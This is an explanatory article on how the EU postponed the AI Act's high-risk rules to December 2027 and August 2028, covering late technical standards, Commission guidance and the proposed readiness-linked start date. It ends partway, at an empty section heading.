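# The delay of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules: the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal and the law it became

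## What the AI Act asks of high-risk systems, and when it was due to apply

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to postpone them until technical standards and guidance were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The European Parliament and the Council, the EU's two legislators, dropped the link to readiness and made the two deadlines fixed dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and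 medical devices.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

The Act sorts AI by the risk of its use, and the duties grow with the risk. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels. The highest covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second covers high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use only under strict requirements. The third covers limited-risk systems, chiefly chatbots and tools that generate images, sound or text, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. All other systems, such as spam filters, have no such duties. The levels can overlap, so a chatbot that interviews job applicants must disclose that it is a machine and also meet the high-risk requirements. General-purpose AI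 models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT, are covered in a separate chapter of the Act.

Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. The first, in Article 6(2), covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. INNOQ's *Annex III*, a plain-language edition of that list, groups them into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and healthcare, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The annex names particular uses within each area, so payroll software is not high-risk merely because it relates to employment.

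According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, which reproduces the text as it stood before the amendment, an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. This exception applies only when the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. However, an Annex III system is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their reliability or performance at work.

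The second route, Article 6(1), is based on product safety law. An AI system is high-risk under this route if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and that product must have a conformity assessment by an outside body before it goes on sale. The Commission's examples include AI in robot-assisted surgery.

Annex I has two sections, which affect manufacturers differently. Section A covers laws built on the EU's common template for product rules, including those for toys, recreational craft, lifts and medical devices (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex I*). The AI Act's requirements apply directly to these products, and manufacturers deal with them in the conformity assessment their products already need. Section B covers sectors with their own approval systems, such as aviation, cars, railways and ships, and since July 2026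 also machinery. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to these products. The substance of the high-risk requirements reaches manufacturers later, through sectoral rules that the Commission must write with those requirements in mind, so new duties for carmakers do not automatically begin on 2 August 2028.

### A CV-screening tool under the Act

Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores job applications against the vacancy and ranks them for the recruiter, and a supermarket chain buys it to fill posts in its shops. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, the software company is the provider because it develops the system and markets it under its own name, and the chain is the deployer because it uses the system professionally and under its own authority. A chain that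 built such a tool for its own hiring would be both. The Act covers anyone who places a system on the EU market, wherever they are based, so it would still apply to the software company if it moved to California.

The tool is plainly high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives automated job matching and ranking as an example of a listed use, and explains the concern that AI in recruitment may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. In another worked example, the Commission rules out the exceptions for a system whose recommendations directly affect which candidates reach an employer. Ranking people by suitability is also hard to describe as anything other than profiling. The case for an exception would be much stronger for a program that only converted CVs into a single file format.

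The provider's first duty, under Article 9, is to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider has to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test whether its measures work. With a CV tool, the obvious risk is discrimination. A model might learn to mark down gaps in employment and so penalise women who took time off to raise children.

Much of that risk comes from the data. Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. If the company trains its model on ten years of hiring decisions, the data will reflect the preferences of the people who made those decisions, and the company has to look for such biases and correct them.

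Article 11 requires technical documentation that is complete before the tool goes on sale and clear enough for an authority to judge whether the system complies. Article 12 requires the tool to log events automatically so that people can later trace how it operated. Article 14, on human oversight, requires the tool to be designed so that the recruiter can understand the limits of a score, stay alert to the temptation to defer to it, and override it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the company must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use.

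Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets all these requirements through a conformity assessment. For most Annex III systems, the provider does this alone. According to the European Parliament and Council's amending regulation, biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III for which notified bodies, independent organisations designated by member states, have a role in the assessment. So nobody outside the software company has to approve the CV tool before it reaches the market. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the relevant articles, lists a signed EU declaration of conformity, the CE marking and registration as the formal steps that go with the assessment.

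The provider must also run a quality management system proportionate to the company's size, monitor the tool after the sale, and report serious incidents to the authorities. Under the Act, serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a provider could have to file a report if its tool is found to discriminate against applicants, even if nobody has been physically harmed.

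The supermarket chain has a shorter list of duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out in full. It must use the tool according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A junior recruiter who isn't allowed to depart from the ranking would not qualify. Where the chain controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the tool and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must stop using it and alert the provider and the authority.

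An employer must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. A deployer of an Annex III system that makes or helps make decisions about people must tell those people, including job applicants, that it is using the system. If the employer were a city council instead of a supermarket, it would also have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use, and it could not use a system missing from the EU database.

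### What a harmonised standard does

Many of these requirements are broad. The Act does not specify how representative data must be to count as "sufficiently representative", or what error rate is acceptable in a CV tool. EU product law usually leaves such detail to harmonised standards. The Commission requests a standard, the European standardisation organisations draft it, and the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes this work for the AI Act, led by two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC.

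Once the reference is published, the law presumes that a system that follows the standard meets the Act's requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*). Following a standard on data quality would therefore create no presumption that the system meets the requirements on human oversight. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption puts the burden on public authorities to prove that the product does not comply.

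Standards are voluntary, and the software company could comply without one. It would have to decide for itself what a representative set of CVs looks like, devise the tests, and justify each choice in its technical documentation. That costs money, especially for a small company with no compliance department. Even then, the company could have misread the law. Because it assesses its own tool, the first outsider to check its reading may be a supervisory authority, years after the sale. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for a breach of these duties, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). A later standard may also set out a different method, and the company may then want to redo part of the work.

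For some other systems, a missing standard rules out a cheaper procedure. A provider of a biometric system may assess it internally only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, and otherwise needs a notified body. Some product laws listed in Section A of Annex I let manufacturers who follow standards skip the outside check. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can skip that check only if standards or common specifications also cover all the AI requirements.

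*Article 41* lets the European Commission write technical rules itself, called common specifications, where suitable standards are missing. Following them creates the same presumption of conformity as following the standards. By late 2025 the standards for high-risk AI were well behind schedule, and the Commission gave this as a main reason for asking for more time.

### The timetable and the package that changed it

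The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules were to apply in four steps, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* listed in the version that preceded the amendment. On 2 February 2025 the definitions, the prohibitions and a duty to ensure AI literacy among staff began to apply. The rules for general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for member states to designate their authorities and adopt rules on penalties. The main date was 2 August 2026, when the high-risk rules for Annex III systems and the transparency duties were to apply and enforcement was to start. The high-risk rules for Annex I systems were to follow on 2 August 2027.

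The Commission proposed to change this through an omnibus, which in EU law-making is a single proposal that amends several existing laws at once, usually to simplify them. An omnibus goes through Parliament and Council like any other bill. The AI proposal covered only the AI Act and one regulation on civil aviation, but it was part of a larger package published the same day. A separate proposal in that package, the data omnibus, would amend the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, along with rules on cookies, data sharing and the reporting of cyber incidents. The package also contained a proposal for a digital wallet that companies could use to identify themselves and exchange documents, and a strategy for making more data available for AI.

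Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy, was in charge of the AI proposal and presented it to the public. Her portfolio includes the AI Act and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

Besides changing the dates, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have eased duties on AI literacy and registration, extended small companies' privileges to somewhat larger ones, moved more supervision to the AI Office and allowed wider use of sensitive data to detect bias. The Commission initially estimated the savings at roughly €297 million to €433 million. A call for evidence on the whole package had closed on 14 October, five weeks before the proposal, with 513 responses.

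For the two high-risk classes the dates developed like this:

| Class | AI Act of 2024 | Proposal of November 2025 | Amending regulation of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems (high-risk because of their use) | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after a Commission decision that adequate support is available; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I systems (high-risk because of the product) | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after that decision; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

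The amending regulation delayed the rules for Annex III systems by sixteen months and those for Annex I systems by twelve. It entered into force six days before the first of these rules had been due to apply.

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of the companies and authorities that make or use them. It does not change the existing prohibitions or the rules for general-purpose models. For example, the Act has banned employers since February 2025 from using emotion recognition on staff, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's revised *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* still gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the transparency duties and for enforcement of everything that already applies. The only delay to the transparency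 duties is four extra months, until 2 December 2026, for generative systems already on the market to mark their output as artificial.

Some parts of Chapter III kept their original dates. The section on notified bodies has applied since August 2025, and the section on standards and conformity assessment since August 2026. Organisations can already apply to become notified bodies, although providers of CV-screening tools do not have to complete a conformity assessment before 2 December 2027.

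## The standards, guidelines and authorities that were not ready

The European Commission argued for more time because necessary work was unfinished, including some of its own. In the explanatory memorandum to its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), it cited the lack of harmonised standards and guidance, and member states' delays in designating their authorities and conformity assessment bodies.

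The standards were the largest gap. When the Commission made its proposal on 19 November 2025, CEN and CENELEC had completed none of the standards it wanted for high-risk AI. By 2 August 2026, the original start date of the rules for Annex III systems, the two bodies had published one, but it did not yet create a presumption of conformity. That presumption took effect on 14 October 2026, and the other standards were still in development a week later.

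### The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC

CEN and CENELEC are associations of national standards bodies. They work on AI through a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in 2021. Its experts come from more than 20 countries and represent large and small companies, universities, consumer groups and NGOs. Staff of the Commission's AI Office also sit in the working groups and advise on whether the drafts meet the Commission's request.

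The Commission sent that request on 22 May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The AI Act's final text did not appear in the Official Journal until 12 July 2024, so JTC 21 spent almost fourteen months working on standards for a law that was not yet final. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC informed the Commission of significant delays, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). That decision replaced the old request with one that matched the adopted Act and moved the deadline to 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines, as the European Parliament's research service notes in *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026).

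People close to the work can hardly have expected ten weeks to be enough. In September 2025 the JTC 21 secretariat told officials from the member states that the first standards would arrive in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. Its slides, in the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), list the new deadline as August 2026, a year later than the date in the decision. The request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend it if drafts are still outstanding then.

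The table below matches the request's ten subjects to the articles of the AI Act and shows how far JTC 21 had got by July 2026. It draws on Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), an update from the national body whose staff run the JTC 21 secretariat, and on Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

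| Subject | AI Act | JTC 21 document | State in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Article 9 | prEN 18228 | In public consultation until 30 July |
| Data quality and governance | Article 10 | prEN 18284; prEN 18283 on bias | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |
| Logging | Article 12 | prEN 18229-1 | In public consultation until 20 August |
| Transparency | Article 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
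| Human oversight | Article 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy | Article 15 | prEN 18281 and prEN 18288, both on computer vision | 18281: consultation over, new vote to come; 18288: in consultation until 16 July |
| Robustness | Article 15 | No separate draft among the main projects | – |
| Cybersecurity | Article 15 | prEN 18282 | In public consultation until 30 July |
| Quality management | Article 17 | EN 18286 | Approved; published that month |
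| Conformity assessment | Article 43 | prEN 18285 | In development |

Eight months earlier, only the quality management draft had reached public consultation. JTC 21 was also still rearranging the set. In late 2025, an earlier Portail Qualité data sheet listed a single draft for logging, transparency and human oversight, and another for accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, logging, transparency and human oversight each had its own document, and only the one on logging was out for comment.

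The set also has gaps. None of its ten subjects is devoted to technical documentation under Article 11. The accuracy drafts in the table deal with computer vision, so they are of little use to the maker of a tool that screens the text of CVs. An international standard on evaluating the accuracy of language-processing systems was also still in development in July 2026.

### Why the drafting took so long

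A European standard takes six years on average, and the Commission now wants to cut that to four, The Brussels Times reported in *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). In 2023, the Commission allowed only a little under two years for the full set of AI standards.

In its September 2025 presentation to member states, the JTC 21 secretariat gave three reasons for the delay: the standards are technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus among many interests takes time, and the committee had attracted many experts who had never drafted a standard. The secretariat also asked national bodies to ensure that their comments were of high quality and reflected a national consensus, which suggests that some earlier comments had fallen short.

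Another difficulty is that the Commission asked for objectively verifiable criteria, and methods to test compliance with them, in standards that must help to eliminate or minimise risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Engineers have long set limits for heat or electrical current, but it is much harder to decide how large a difference a recruitment tool may produce between the scores of male and female applicants, and that decision is partly political.

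JTC 21 could not simply adopt existing international standards either. ISO and IEC, the international counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, had published a standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. But the Commission's request allows international standards as a basis only where they are compatible with the Act's aims, definitions and obligations. In September 2024 the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC. The committee wrote its own quality management standard, which Adam Leon Smith calls "home-grown" in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a post in his newsletter on AI standards.

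By the autumn of 2025 the secretariat had already shortened administrative steps and found more staff. In October CEN and CENELEC adopted further measures, which their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided that a draft could skip the final vote if national members supported it in the public consultation. They aimed to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

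If the vote is skipped, comments from the consultation cannot be addressed until the next edition, so the first may still contain a flaw that somebody has already pointed out. The Commission is the remaining safeguard, because it checks each published standard against the Act before citing it in the Official Journal.

The small drafting group also sharpened an older complaint that the public cannot see who writes these rules. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business influence in Brussels, took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry with a letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In an access-to-documents case described by the Ombudsman, a complainant had asked the Commission in May 2025 for the affiliations of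 the JTC 21 experts and the minutes of its Working Group 2, which is responsible for the quality management standard. The Commission replied at the end of August. On 27 November 2026 the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure greater openness in the standards work, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Making the work more open while also speeding it up is not easy, particularly when a small group is finishing the drafts.

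### One standard from draft to legal effect

EN 18286, the quality management standard, is the only standard that has completed the whole procedure. It covers how providers should set up and maintain the management system that Article 17 requires, including who is responsible for what, how to control an AI system over its lifetime and which records to keep.

Working Group 2 prepared the draft, and CEN and CENELEC submitted it for enquiry on 30 October 2025, almost two and a half years after the Commission's original request. During enquiry, national standards bodies collect public comments and send in their positions. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry from that time, *prEN 18286*, shows that the draft reached this stage seven weeks late and that publication was planned for 31 January 2027.

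JTC 21 then dealt with the comments and put the text to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026, seven and a half months after the enquiry began. A later entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, gives 2 December 2026 as the due date for that stage and 4 August 2026 as the new publication date. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and announced its publication on 30 July. The first AI Act standard therefore appeared six months earlier than planned when the enquiry began, even though JTC 21 held the vote it could have skipped.

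CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), presents EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. The standard did not yet have the legal effect that this term implies, because the Commission still had to review it. The Commission's general FAQ explains that it checks whether a standard accurately reflects the law before publishing the reference. The review and citation took another three months. EN 18286 has created a presumption of conformity since 14 October 2026, after the Commission published an implementing decision in the Official Journal.

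EN 18286 took eleven and a half months to go from the start of its public consultation to legal effect. Danish Standards expected the consultation on the data and bias standards, which matter most to the maker of a CV-screening tool, to begin in September 2026. At the same pace, those standards would take effect in roughly August or September 2027, about three months before the rules for Annex III systems start to apply on 2 December 2027. A provider that then found its training data inadequate would have little time to collect new data, retrain the model and test it again. The standards could arrive sooner if they skipped the formal vote, but a poor result in the consultation or a critical review by the Commission would delay them.

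### The Commission's own guidelines

Before a company needs any standard, it has to know whether its system is high-risk. Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines on that question by 2 February 2026, with a comprehensive list of examples of systems that are high-risk and not high-risk. The guidelines were not yet due when the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, but it later missed the deadline. It then missed a second one, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU Commission Delays Critical AI Act High-Risk System Guidance for Second Time*.

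By June 2026 the Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were still a draft. Mondaq's legal commentary *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that the Commission treats a system's intended purpose as decisive. The provider has to assess that purpose before the sale, and a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. Human oversight does not exempt a system, since it is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. A vendor could not, for example, argue that its ranking tool is not high-risk because a recruiter makes the final choice.

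The Commission also wants to assess combined systems as a whole when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A company could not, then, avoid the rules by selling one program that extracts data from CVs and another that turns it into a score.

The emphasis on intended purpose is harder to apply to general chatbots. A recruiter might paste fifty CVs into one and ask for the best five. If the chatbot's provider never intended it for recruitment, this use does not make it high-risk for that provider. But under Article 25, a user who gives a system a new, high-risk purpose can become its provider, with all the duties described earlier. Many employers would be surprised to learn this, which shows why other guidelines are needed alongside those on classification.

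The Commission had plenty of companions in mind. The memorandum to the proposal lists twelve sets of guidelines in preparation, including those on classification. Several would explain the core of the high-risk regime:

- the requirements themselves, and the obligations of providers and deployers
- the division of responsibility between companies along the supply chain, which would cover the recruiter with the chatbot
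- substantial modification, meaning a change to a system that is large enough to require a new conformity assessment
- monitoring after the sale, and the reporting of serious incidents
- the fundamental rights impact assessment, with a template
- a simpler form of quality management for smaller companies

The remaining items concern the transparency duties, the designation of conformity assessment bodies, and the overlap with other EU laws such as the GDPR, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Commission also promised to prioritize guidance on the Act's research exemptions, which developers of medicines and medical devices had asked for.

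This was a long list for rules due to start less than nine months later. The European Commission had already issued guidelines on the prohibited practices and on the definition of an AI system, but neither explains how to build a compliant high-risk system. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council still cited late guidance as one reason for the new dates, and they gave the Commission until August and September 2027 for some of the outstanding items. The Commission itself was responsible for the guidelines, unlike the late standards, which were the responsibility of CEN and CENELEC.

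### National authorities and notified bodies

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. Each state needs at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market and can impose penalties, and one notifying authority, which assesses and designates notified bodies. A state cannot designate notified bodies until it has a notifying authority.

The Commission complained of delays with both in November 2025, three months after the deadline. In July 2026 Parliament and Council again cited the late establishment of national authorities as a reason for the postponement. Their recitals do not specify how many of the 27 member states were behind, or which ones, so it is hard to judge how widespread the problem was. In Ireland, for example, FoxxeLabs reported that the government was still preparing a bill in 2026 to create an AI Office of Ireland as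 the central coordinating authority, with a target date of 1 August 2026, a year after the EU deadline.

A notified body may assess only the kinds of AI system for which a member state has designated it, but the AI Act gave authorities no common way to describe those kinds. Parliament and Council added a list of codes for this purpose in the amending regulation, eleven months after the rules on notified bodies had begun to apply. One group of codes refers to the product laws in Section A of Annex I, a second to biometric systems, and a third to the underlying technology. An authority can combine codes to approve a body for a particular product and a particular type of AI.

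The amending regulation also lets an organisation seek designation under both the AI Act and a product law, such as the one on medical devices, through a single application and assessment if the product law provides for this. An organisation covered by several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act.

As a stopgap, bodies already notified under the product laws in Section A may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in late January 2028, six months before the rules for Annex I systems start to apply. Manufacturers who seek assessment before then can use this arrangement, but those who wait until the summer of 2028 will need a body designated under the AI Act.

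### Why the Commission did not write the technical rules itself

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications as a fallback when standards are late. It can do so if the standards organisations miss their deadline and the standards are unlikely to be cited in the Official Journal within a reasonable period. By September 2025, CEN and CENELEC had missed their deadline. It was debatable whether the second condition was met, since JTC 21 was promising its first standards for the second half of 2026.

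In early 2026 CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* described a Commission plan to issue non-binding guidelines if the standards remained unavailable. It cited documents seen by the news site Euractiv. The guidelines would tell companies what the Commission expects without creating new obligations, and so ease the pressure for another postponement. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, contrasts the guidelines with common specifications, which it calls binding, though a provider may depart from those specifications if it justifies that its own solution is at least equivalent. A provider that departs from a harmonised standard does not have to explain why it chose another route.

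There were practical reasons for caution about common specifications. The Commission would have had to answer the same questions that were holding up JTC 21, probably with help from many of the same experts. It also has to consult the Act's advisory forum, a body of outside stakeholders, when it drafts common specifications, and in June 2025 it still described the forum as yet to be set up. Companies that had adapted to the Commission's specifications in 2026 might have had to adapt again to the standards in 2027.

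The Commission could have overcome these obstacles. If it had begun work on common specifications when the first deadline passed in April 2025, it would have had sixteen months before the original start date. It could also have covered only the articles where the draft standards were furthest behind, such as those on data and human oversight. The Commission now seems to regard this fallback as too hard to use. According to The Brussels Times, in October 2026 it proposed a reform of the EU's standards law that would clarify when common specifications are appropriate and allow interim results of standards work to support conformity.

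### Could companies have complied anyway?

Companies could arguably have prepared without waiting for the standards, which are voluntary. The requirements for high-risk systems have been public since July 2024, two years before they were due to apply. The maker of a CV-screening tool assesses its own product, so it did not have to wait for a notified body or a national authority. The requested standards also cover the duties of providers, so a supermarket chain that uses the tool does not need them to put a competent person in charge of it or to keep its logs for six months.

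Companies also had material to work from. By July 2026 the international committee on AI standards had published 44 documents, including a series on data quality, a series on the robustness of neural networks and a specification on treating unwanted bias. None of them creates a presumption of conformity under the Act, but a company that followed them would have had a serious answer to an inspector's questions. The draft of EN 18286 had also been open for public comment since the autumn of 2025.

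The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, although the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for them by October 2026. The Commission points providers of these models to a code of practice instead. This shows that part of the Act can start without standards. It is weaker evidence that the high-risk rules could have started without equivalent support, because the code gave model providers detailed guidance that makers of high-risk systems lacked. There are also far fewer developers of large general-purpose models than companies selling high-risk systems, and many of those companies are small.

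Industry replied that voluntary standards are indispensable in practice. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, called them the cornerstone of legally compliant implementation in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards* and asked for 24 more months, longer than Parliament and Council later granted. In the same paper, it urged the Commission to draw on existing industry practice wherever possible. This request weakens the claim that companies had nothing to work with, but a company following industry practice still could not be sure that an authority would accept it.

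Supporters of strong AI rules can take the same view of the standards. *Making digital regulation work*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, calls them the most important element for putting the Act into practice. If 27 countries apply words like "sufficiently representative" without a common measure, a tool might pass in Portugal and fail in Poland. Parliament and Council cited this risk of uneven application when they explained why timely support matters.

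The objection about missing authorities is less convincing for an ordinary provider. Without a supervisor, a company has nobody to ask for guidance, but nobody can fine it either. The people its tool assesses lose more, because they have no authority to turn to. A member state's delay in setting up its authority is therefore a stronger reason to put pressure on that state than to release companies from their duties.

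Providers of biometric systems could not use internal assessment, because neither harmonised standards nor common specifications existed for the requirements in August 2026. They needed a notified body instead, and if no member state had designated one for biometric AI, they had no lawful way to put a new system on the market. For systems intended for the police or immigration services, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, so a country without such an authority could have blocked its own purchases.

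The claim that the rules could not work without these tools is true for some systems but exaggerated for most. Parliament and Council made the more modest claim that the compliance burden was heavier than expected and that the implementation costs did not justify keeping the original date. For CV-screening systems, the choice in 2026 was between protecting applicants early, with higher costs and some legal uncertainty for companies, and protecting them later under clearer rules. A shorter delay, only for biometric systems and products that need an outside assessment, would have covered the cases where compliance was impossible. Makers of recruitment and credit-scoring systems would then have had to work from the text of the Act, the international standards and whatever guidance the Commission could finish in time.

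## The Commission's proposal to tie the start date to readiness

Because standards and guidance were late, the European Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start some months after it had decided that companies had enough support to comply, rather than on a later fixed date. It included final deadlines in case it never made that decision. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that Parliament and Council kept only the final deadlines in their provisional agreement. The readiness test therefore never took effect, but companies had to plan around it for months.

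### How the test would have worked

Article 113 of the AI Act sets the dates when different parts of the Act begin to apply. The Commission wanted to add a point (d), under which it would adopt a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance with Chapter III are available". The high-risk rules would start six months after that decision for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for Annex I systems. If the Commission made no decision, or made it too late, the rules would start on the backstop dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

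The start date for each class was therefore the earlier of two dates:

- **Annex III systems:** the decision date plus 6 months, or 2 December 2027
- **Annex I systems:** the decision date plus 12 months, or 2 August 2028

| Date of the Commission's decision | Start for Annex III systems | Start for Annex I systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 1 July 2028 |
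| No decision | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |

If the Commission had adopted its decision on 1 July 2027, the six months for Annex III systems would have ended on 1 January 2028. This is after their backstop, so the backstop would have applied instead. The twelve months for Annex I systems would have ended on 1 July 2028, about a month before their backstop, so the decision would have set their start date.

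Because of the backstops, a decision would have brought the Annex III date forward only if it came before 2 June 2027, and the Annex I date only if it came before 2 August 2027. A decision on 1 June 2027 would have moved the Annex III date by one day.

Under the test, the rules for Annex III systems could not have started on the original date of 2 August 2026, because the Commission could not make a decision under the new law until it was in force. If the proposal had entered into force unchanged on 27 July 2026, when the amending regulation did, and the Commission had made its decision the same day, the rules would have started on 27 January 2027. That would have left the Commission a window of just over ten months in which to set the start date.

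The European Commission justified the longer period for Annex I systems by citing the gap between the original dates. But that gap was twelve months, and the proposal reduced it to six months if a decision set the dates, or eight if the backstops applied. Bulgaria's reply to questions from the Council presidency, published in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), gave a more practical reason: providers of Annex III systems need less time because those systems depend less on standards and outside assessment.

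### Why the Commission wanted a movable date

In mid-2025, well before the proposal, Virkkunen said the Commission should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards and guidelines were late, according to *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. She also said industry needed legal certainty because the debate about a delay had already made companies less willing to engage with the process.

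Two days after publishing the proposal, the Commission presented its reasons to officials from the member states, in slides that make up the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). It again said that the standards and the national authorities were late. These are reasons for a delay, but they don't explain why the new date had to be movable.

The Commission addressed that question in a later presentation, on 15 December, which the Council of the EU also circulated. It said that the existing timetable had not matched the time the preparatory work required, and that it wanted to apply that lesson. Tying the start date to the support tools would mean that companies had them before the duties began, and the backstops would keep the timetable predictable.

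This argument has some merit, since CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines for the standards and a new fixed date could have proved just as unrealistic. But the backstops were fixed dates too, and the rules would have started on them whether or not the standards existed. When governments asked what would happen in that case, the Commission replied that it was preparing guidelines to use in the meantime and that providers can comply without standards. If guidelines without standards would be enough in December 2027, the case for waiting depended largely on the guidelines, which the Commission was writing itself.

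The Commission did not compare a movable date with a fixed one in an impact assessment. In its explanatory memorandum, it said that the amendments were technical and that it saw no policy options it could meaningfully test against each other. Yet a simple postponement was an obvious alternative. Three weeks later Denmark, which then chaired the Council's meetings, presented this option to the other governments in a discussion note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025). The governments could support the Commission's mechanism; support it with a stronger role for member states and the AI Board, where their representatives sit; choose a timetable that did not depend on support measures; or suggest something else.

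### What would have counted as "adequate"

The proposed article did not define "adequate measures". In a recital, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles of an EU law, the Commission wrote that these measures "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines. So the Commission would not have had to wait for all three, and could have considered other measures.

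The Commission deliberately left the conditions open. In a presentation on 1 December, which the Council of the EU also circulated, it explained that it wanted some flexibility, for example if individual standards were at different stages of completion. Two weeks later it told governments that its requests to CEN and CENELEC covered every aspect for which it considered support tools necessary, and that it would write guidelines as a temporary substitute for the most delayed standards. That suggests a checklist of the ten subjects in the request, each to be covered by a standard or by guidelines. But the checklist was not in the proposed law, and the Commission could have changed its mind.

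The wording could have allowed the Commission to declare the support adequate on the basis of guidelines alone. Good guidelines might have been enough for the maker of a CV-screening tool to work with, although they create no presumption of conformity. But they would not have let providers of biometric systems assess their own products, so those providers would still have had to find a notified body.

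The recital also gave the late establishment of national authorities as a reason for the delay, but did not list functioning authorities among the measures that would end the delay. The Commission could therefore have begun the waiting period before the rules applied while some member states still had nobody to supervise them.

The choice between standards and guidelines would probably have decided the start date. If the data and bias standards take as long as the first AI Act standard, they will arrive too late for a decision to bring either backstop date forward. An earlier start would have been possible only if the Commission had settled for guidelines or an incomplete set of standards.

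### One decision, and who would make it

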